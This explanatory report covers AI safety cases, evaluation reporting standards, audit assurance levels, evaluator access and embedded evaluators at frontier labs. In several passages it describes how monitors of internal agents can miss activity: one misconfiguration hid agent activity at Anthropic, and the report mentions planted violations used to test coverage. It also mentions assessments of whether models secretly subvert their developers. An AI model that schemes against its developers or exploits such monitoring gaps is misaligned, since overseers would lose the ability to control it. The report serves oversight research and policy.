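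OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star." It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment.

OpenAI put some of this into practice quickly. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI Has Introduced Control Room*, a Russian article from November. By then, every research task in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case, and a central system could stop a task within 35 seconds.

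### Who has published a case

No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model by the end of November 2026. Anthropic published outlines of possible arguments in 2024 but called them sketches, and estimated that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the main risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

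The nearest published equivalents are Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company plans to issue every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says they describe the threats, evidence, safeguards and overall risk. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR reviewed one report and questioned its methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

OpenAI's safety cases remain internal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance to each new stage, with possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI also signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments that would complement its safety cases.

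An outside assessment can complement a safety case without reviewing all of it. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Favourable findings would support a safety argument about loss of control, but someone would still have to show that they were sufficient.

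### Who has to prove what

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The alternative is to let developers proceed until a regulator can show that a model is causing or is likely to cause harm.

Both sides can appeal to "evidence-based policy" because hardly anyone would object to using evidence, and the phrase doesn't specify how much a government needs before it acts. Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers used a version of the phrase in the title of a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites that article, proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, help establish what scientists agree on.

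Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that setting the bar for evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. These examples are fair warnings about a tactic, but in both cases the harm turned out to be real, and a list of false alarms would support the opposite lesson.

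Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes closer to that lesson. Its two writers, long sceptical of predictions of environmental catastrophe, want people to examine the supposed routes to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking risk figures. They expect new risks to look much like old ones, and useful measures to be less sweeping than the alarm suggests. They don't claim expertise in AI, and they accept that it brings real risks which developers and governments must address. Their demand for a concrete route to harm is reasonable, and a developer's claim that no such route exists should be held to the same standard.

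Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, say governments face an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report favours laws that generate evidence, such as California's SB 53, under which companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies can check their claims. Casper and colleagues likewise think regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They propose 15 goals for doing so and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the *Science* article, also helped write the Carnegie report, and their co-author Dawn Song advised on it, so supporting evidence-based policy doesn't commit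 anyone to waiting.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Precautions are expensive even when a company adopts them voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and its stricter security significantly delayed research.

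Whether such costs are worthwhile depends on the probability and size of the harm they prevent. Suppose delaying a release to improve its safeguards would cost $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe if one was otherwise going to happen. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe is above 1%, or above 2% if the new safeguards would work only half the time. A regulator that had to be 95% sure of harm before acting could not act if the chance was 50%, even though the delay would prevent an expected loss of 25 to 50 times its cost.

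There is a strong case against requiring proof of harm when the possible harm is catastrophic, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for the first disaster. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that he hoped it would help prevent such an attack, or at least speed up an informed debate that could prevent a second or third.

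But the same calculation limits what regulators should demand of developers. If the delay cost $50 billion in lost medical and economic benefits, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 50% to justify it. And a rule requiring developers to prove that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year would effectively ban models that might be harmless, because no current evidence could meet that standard.

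Developers have the models, the logs and most of the expertise, and putting more of the burden of proof on them would give them better incentives. If regulators had to prove harm, a developer could leave them with less evidence by testing less. If developers had to show safety, they would have a reason to test thoroughly, but they would also be tempted to make a weak argument look strong, so independent reviewers would have to guard against that.

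OpenAI has accepted the burden of proof in principle. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, it proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A shared rule would reduce that disadvantage. The proposal leaves people to decide what counts as "sufficient", and perplexity can't show whether a model's abilities lie in biology, hacking or something harmless.

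The burden of proof can differ between measures. A plausible risk should be enough to justify requiring companies to disclose test results, because disclosure costs little and governments can repeal the requirement if it proves useless. Before imposing expensive safeguards or a halt, a regulator should have to describe a credible route to serious harm. The developer should then have to show why its system doesn't make harm by that route too likely.

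The burden of proof should also depend on whether a decision can be undone. A company that pauses unnecessarily can resume a few weeks later, and one that releases a closed model too soon can withdraw it, though perhaps not before it has done harm, but nobody can recall published weights. Casper expects a very large AI-enabled attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one, which is harder to safeguard. A developer should therefore have to provide more evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through a service it can shut off.

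## Reporting the evidence and having it checked

A developer that accepts the burden of proof must convince outsiders, most of whom see only the report it publishes with a model, often called a model card or system card. If the report gives a score but leaves out the number of questions, the tools the model had or the score that would have counted as dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A disclosure standard sets out what the report must contain, but checking whether the contents are true requires an audit.

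### What a report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving all the required detail.

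| Group | What the report must state | An example of what full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Which ability and threat each test concerns; whether its score is strong evidence that the ability is present or absent; one sample question with an answer | The score ranges that would count, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
| Construction and marking (9) | The number of questions; the answer format; who wrote the answer key. If people marked the answers: who they were, how they worked and whether they agreed. If a model did: which model, its instructions and whether anyone checked its marks | A statistic for how closely the markers agreed |
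| Elicitation (3) | The model version; the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools and other methods used | The limits on time and tokens |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; their uncertainty; results under other test conditions, or a statement that there are none | The number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: how many and how qualified; their scores; their time and resources. If not: the reason, and another comparison | How the developer motivated the participants |
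| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; how performance may soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements | Whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance |

A single test normally has to meet at most 23 of these criteria, because some apply only when people mark the answers and others only when a model does. Which baseline criteria apply also depends on whether people took the test.

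The requirement to state what would have changed the conclusion is especially useful, because a developer can't satisfy it by adding more description. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented sample answer that lists five warning signs, such as novices improving by 30 percentage points with the model's help. In this example, the developer has told the British and American AI institutes in advance that any three signs would put the model in a higher risk tier, so a reader can check whether the developer followed its own rule.

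STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a poor test can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see that it is poor. Grading only the reporting makes reports easier to grade consistently, but a high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

Canada's AI Safety Institute has a shorter list that applies to all evaluators and all kinds of test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of the Canadian industry ministry, gives five minimum items:

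- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- what the evaluator measured and how
- the model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest.

The last item is a useful addition to STREAM, which covers the affiliations of graders and benchmark designers but has no general criterion for the evaluator's own interests.

### Withholding dangerous details

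Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers or spoil the test. The Canadian list of details to withhold includes techniques for defeating safeguards, test sets that could end up in a later model's training data, and questions that contain weapons instructions. It recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer that has to fix the problem. Evaluators can still publish how they built and validated a secret dataset, and perhaps some synthetic examples.

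STREAM similarly lets a developer black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question. The developer can also leave out sensitive methods without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body.

A reader can often judge a result without seeing the secret parts. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 55% on a private virology test, below science students' 60%, and concludes that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. The developer keeps the questions secret but discloses that there were 48 and that the model answered each once. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 14 points either way. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's true score could be as high as 69%, above the students' 60%. The reader can work this out from the number of questions, which is harmless to disclose.

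The reader still couldn't tell whether the questions resembled the problems an attacker would face. For that, they would have to rely on the independent body's statement. It should specify what the body read and concluded, because a statement that the developer "consulted" an institute would be almost worthless.

### How three published reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

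| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Which test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 | Laboratory protocols |
| OpenAI's o3 | 8 of 22 | Long-form questions on biological risk |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Its best-reported test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Its best-reported test |

At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria, so the developers could have improved considerably by copying each other. No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have overturned its conclusions. The missing elicitation details matter most, because a low score is hard to interpret without them.

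Gaps like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer. The test's designers later used a harder version, which requires the model to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden real progress. OpenAI couldn't have followed the designers' recommended method, which came out after its report, but it could have warned readers that the format could affect the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

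All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. Before finalising the grades, they invited the companies to object. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the grades show how far practice was from the standard but not whether developers would follow it. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

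A single overall grade would add another difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much each item counts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a scorecard that gives safety evaluations 25% of the marks and risk mitigations only 4%. A developer could disclose nothing about its safeguards and still score 96%, even if its case for releasing the model depended entirely on them.

Better reporting also can't show when a developer misreports its results or leaves out the bad ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that collects published AI test results, has the same limit because it covers only the public record, and finding what a company left out requires access to the company.

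### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also judge whether a company follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

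An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lower levels, auditors mostly reach conclusions about one system. As the level rises, they assume less, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine more of the company. Only at AAL-4 can they rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

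Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 95% of attempts by its internal agents to break their restrictions. The table shows what audits of this claim might involve. The details and lengths are invented to illustrate the levels.

| Level | What the auditor might see | What the auditor takes on trust | Possible length | Conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A copy of the monitor, which the auditor tests with planted violations | That the copy matches the live system and that the system covers every agent | A few weeks | The monitor caught 95% of these violations in this set-up |
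| AAL-2 | Live settings, incident records and interviews with staff | That the records are complete and staff aren't hiding anything important | A few months | The monitoring probably works as the company describes |
| AAL-3 | Data that the auditor collects directly from all the relevant systems | That the company hasn't organised an elaborate deception | A year, with repeat visits | The monitoring works, even if some records or staff are unreliable |
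| AAL-4 | Enough to account for all the company's computing and agents | Almost nothing | Continuous | The company could not have hidden a major failure |

If a fault in the live system keeps 30% of agent activity from reaching the monitors, the monitors catch 95% of the violations in the remaining 70%, or only about 67% of all violations. An AAL-1 audit could miss this fault and still report its test results accurately.

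In 2026, an evaluator from METR found a similar fault at Anthropic. Changing a single setting made the company's system misclassify the activity of internal agents, and that activity was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Brundage and colleagues placed best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1. They think all frontier developers should start at that level and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to make them feasible.

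For now, audits are better at finding mistakes than fraud. They would still be useful, because many of the known failures of 2026 involved misconfigured test environments, which an honest company would want an auditor to find. But a government that suspected a company of running a secret training project could not confirm the suspicion or rule it out with an AAL-2 audit.

An audit's conclusions also need a rule for when they expire. Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company replaced the monitor. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automated checks of things that can change quickly.

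### How access affects error

External evaluators can miss a dangerous ability that a model has (a false negative) or report one that it lacks (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that better access reduces both kinds of error. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have.

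An evaluator who can test only the public version of a model may mistake a refusal for inability. Limits on the number of requests also weaken the evidence, because a few failed attempts do little to show that the model can't do a task.

Some kinds of access let evaluators find things that sampling would probably miss. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to log-probabilities, which the model uses to choose each word, the evaluator could find that answer's probability directly. Deeper access to a model's internals also makes attempts to defeat its safeguards more effective.

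More time mainly prevents false alarms, because it lets evaluators debug a test and repeat a surprising result. Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. Poor access can therefore also determine which questions the evaluator asks.

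The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match the Code's wording. These levels describe how much access an evaluator gets, whereas AALs grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Access level | Model access and information | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the Code |
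|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals and gets substantial information | A large jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all of the model's internals, train it further and see comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

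This would give evaluators and companies a common vocabulary, but the third column is circular because someone, usually the developer, has to decide that an update is minor before the evaluators have tested it. A standard could let evaluators move to the next access level if their early results are surprising.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, one condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the claim is sensible, because prompting a model may be sufficient for a knowledge test but would be useless for checking whether monitors cover all of a company's agents. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the Code describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary. A developer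 and an evaluator could therefore disagree about what is sufficient, and the developer controls the access.

Deeper access also has risks. An evaluator could work out details of a model's design from its log-probabilities, leak a way around the safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to a rival. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms on their own premises. Other industries already protect secrets in these ways, so confidentiality is a better reason to control access than to refuse it.

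### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower view

Developers have described a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments lists three functions. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise that the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test for its internal use.

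Only the first two functions provide an independent check. An expert who helps design a company's test joins the team whose work needs outside review, so a standard shouldn't let developers count that help as an outside assessment.

The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal processes and don't replace them. It lets developers decide when to hire assessors and how deep the assessments go, and it excludes wider auditing from its report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and examine the company as a whole.

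The sharpest disagreement is over confidential information. The Forum would provide "only the minimum information necessary". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators receive whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. The Forum's rule protects trade secrets better and suits a narrow task such as repeating one benchmark. But it works badly for finding unknown problems, since nobody can say in advance which information will be necessary. Under that rule, METR might never have asked about the setting that hid Anthropic's agents from the company's monitors, because it would not have known the setting existed.

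The Forum is right that few organisations can do this work well and that repeating every test would be expensive. It also notes that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it works in practice. That is a good reason to let evaluators see the system as well as the documents.

### Who pays and who may publish

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably not qualify under that rule, though it may still do honest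 work.

Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This removes the fee, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time. If every developer paid into a shared fund and an independent body used it to appoint evaluators, that would deal with both problems. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on a payment model, but they want alternatives explored urgently. They also recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

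Publication terms matter as much as money. In November 2026, METR released a study, based on sensitive data and staff interviews, which concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that METR had complete independence in its conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

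The second reason is serious because publishing methods for faster development could increase the danger METR was studying. But METR said the redactions included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reasoning on the most important point. One remedy would be to show the full report to a second independent body, which could publish its opinion on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

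Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are better than terms that give the company a general right to redact. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

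Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They also mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. A standard should prohibit this, because if developers could cancel unfavourable audits, the published ones would look reassuring no matter how many problems auditors had found.

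### The embedded evaluators of 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems and staff similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR tried embedded evaluation at Anthropic in March 2026, and the Hugging Face attack led to another assessment at OpenAI that summer.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled general support. Later that month, President Trump encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator as part of the White House accord, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers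 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

By the end of November, both companies had made arrangements. The table includes the two earlier assessments for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Evaluator and developer | Size | Subject | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | METR at Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | It covered a narrow area |
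| July and August | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days on site | The Hugging Face attack | Evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data |
| Announced by early October | Accenture at Anthropic | Not stated | Safety practices, including how Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays an existing business partner |
| Announced by mid-October | METR at Anthropic | Six people | Safety practices and risks, with employee-level access | The team is small |
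| Agreed on 16 November | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Access depends on what the assessment needs |

Apollo and the three other evaluators that signed with OpenAI that day can get unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, but only as each evaluation requires. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention the promise. This is much deeper access than evaluators usually had before, but Mowshowitz is right that access limited to a task differs from an employee's access.

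Such teams may be too small to do the job. A director at the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. His concern about staffing is hard to dispute. Apollo's assessment amounts to two years of one person's work. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

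A small team can still find a serious fault, as METR's single evaluator did, but it can't credibly report that there are no others. A standard should therefore require evaluators to state which systems they examined and which they didn't have time for. Ziosi and colleagues add that few organisations have the resources for rigorous external evaluations. The same groups may end up assessing every developer and missing the same kinds of problems each time.

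Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend first assessing how a developer monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models are aligned. They want assessments to be continuous. A senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The developer would publish its plan for each recommendation it accepts. Eventually, particularly serious problems that the developer fails to address could also be taken to a government body. Continuous assessment would help evaluators notice changes, but evaluators who spend years working alongside a developer's staff may start to share the staff's assumptions, so they should probably rotate.

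### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which raised doubts about whether its staff would feel free to do so. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations,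 and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next.

OpenAI denies this account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with third parties. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

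These statements don't specify what each researcher allegedly shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the agreement doesn't resolve the concern about staff, because an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator nothing.

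A standard could reduce that uncertainty. Before an assessment starts, the developer and evaluator would agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss and which need approval. Staff could speak to evaluators privately, and a developer that disciplined someone over such a conversation would have to explain why in writing to an independent person. These rules would also protect developers, because an employee who leaked real secrets could no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood what was allowed.

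### Accrediting and auditing the auditors

Anyone can currently call themselves a frontier AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so an organisation might, for example, qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biology. The Frontier Model Forum also wants accreditation for assessors, so accreditation has support from both sides of the argument about access.

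Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it applied. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope it could adapt as quickly as the private sector, though needing government approval might slow it down. Separately, they want companies, insurers and donors to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

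Brundage and colleagues' main worry about quality is that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. It is easier to confirm that a company has a monitoring policy than to find out whether its monitors work, and a cheap auditor who checks only for the policy may win more business. Developers can also prepare for a fixed list of checks, just as they can train models for a known benchmark. Brundage and colleagues would keep a standard process but let auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected.

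If every auditor chooses different methods, two companies' results become hard to compare, and a developer can dismiss an unwelcome finding as one auditor's opinion. A compromise would be to require all auditors to use the same short set of core methods, and to reserve a substantial share of each audit's time for whatever the auditor thinks most worrying.

The oversight body should also test how well auditors find faults. With a company's agreement, it could plant harmless faults, such as an agent that the monitors don't cover, and count how many the auditors find. An auditor who only checked paperwork would do badly on this test. If auditors found 12 of 20 faults, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Combining results from several audits would narrow that range.

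Strict accreditation could also make the shortage of auditors worse. If only two organisations qualify, developers may wait months for an audit, or the auditors may rush. Lower requirements would produce more auditors but also more worthless certificates. Tiered accreditation offers a way round this. New organisations could start by checking limited claims about less dangerous systems, then qualify for harder work once they had shown they could find real faults.

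## Where to set the baseline

Auditors can establish that a developer's monitors catch 95% of planted violations, but they can't say whether 95% is enough until somebody sets a minimum. A standards body could set this baseline at what most developers already do, what the best developer does, or what is needed to address the risk, even if no developer does it.

| Yardstick | What it rewards | How it changes | How developers can game it |
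|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Keeping up with the majority | It rises or falls with the majority | They can all hold back together |
| Best existing practice | Copying good ideas quickly | It rises with each new practice, but can fall if the leader retreats | They can avoid being the first to adopt something expensive |
| What the risk demands | Reducing harm | It tightens as models and attackers improve, and loosens as society's defences do | They can choose favourable assumptions for the risk estimate |

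Common practice is the easiest baseline to defend, because no company can call it impossible to meet. But the usual precautions may still be inadequate, and in 1932 an American court refused to treat common practice as proof of adequate care.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. Hand reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions were "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

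The case is a strong argument against using common practice alone as the baseline. It is less helpful about precautions that nobody has invented, because radios in 1928 were cheap, reliable and already on sale. An AI developer that never hires an outside auditor is like the tug owner, but one that can't prove its model will never resist human control is not, because nobody knows how to prove that.

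The EU's Code of Practice requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A method could therefore qualify once researchers have demonstrated it, even if no company uses it. The requirement also rises as methods improve, without anyone redrafting the Code.

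The forefront can be hard to identify, though. Removing dangerous biology from training data worked well in models with 6.9 billion parameters, but a developer could reasonably dispute whether it is the state of the art for a far larger model. A company with a better method could also keep it secret so that regulators don't expect it. And even the most advanced method may not be good enough for the most dangerous models.

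### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed measurement of the gap between common and best practice is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Their 65 criteria adapt risk management principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

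The criteria cover four areas, weighted equally in the overall score. Risk identification means finding possible dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation means setting a risk tolerance and turning it into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and risk governance covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks.

The researchers scored each framework on each criterion at 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (exemplary). They weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for every score.

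| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
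| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** | **18%** |
| **Best score on every criterion** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** |

A framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would take its testing schedule from Anthropic (100%), account of elicitation from OpenAI (90%), annual outside audits from G42 (90%) and safety drills from NVIDIA (75%). The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt risk committees and internal auditors, which banks and nuclear operators already use.

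Even the combined framework would score only 39% in risk analysis, and SaferAI's researchers suggest that mature methods may not exist yet. A standard based on best existing practice would therefore greatly improve governance but still leave large gaps in how companies measure risk.

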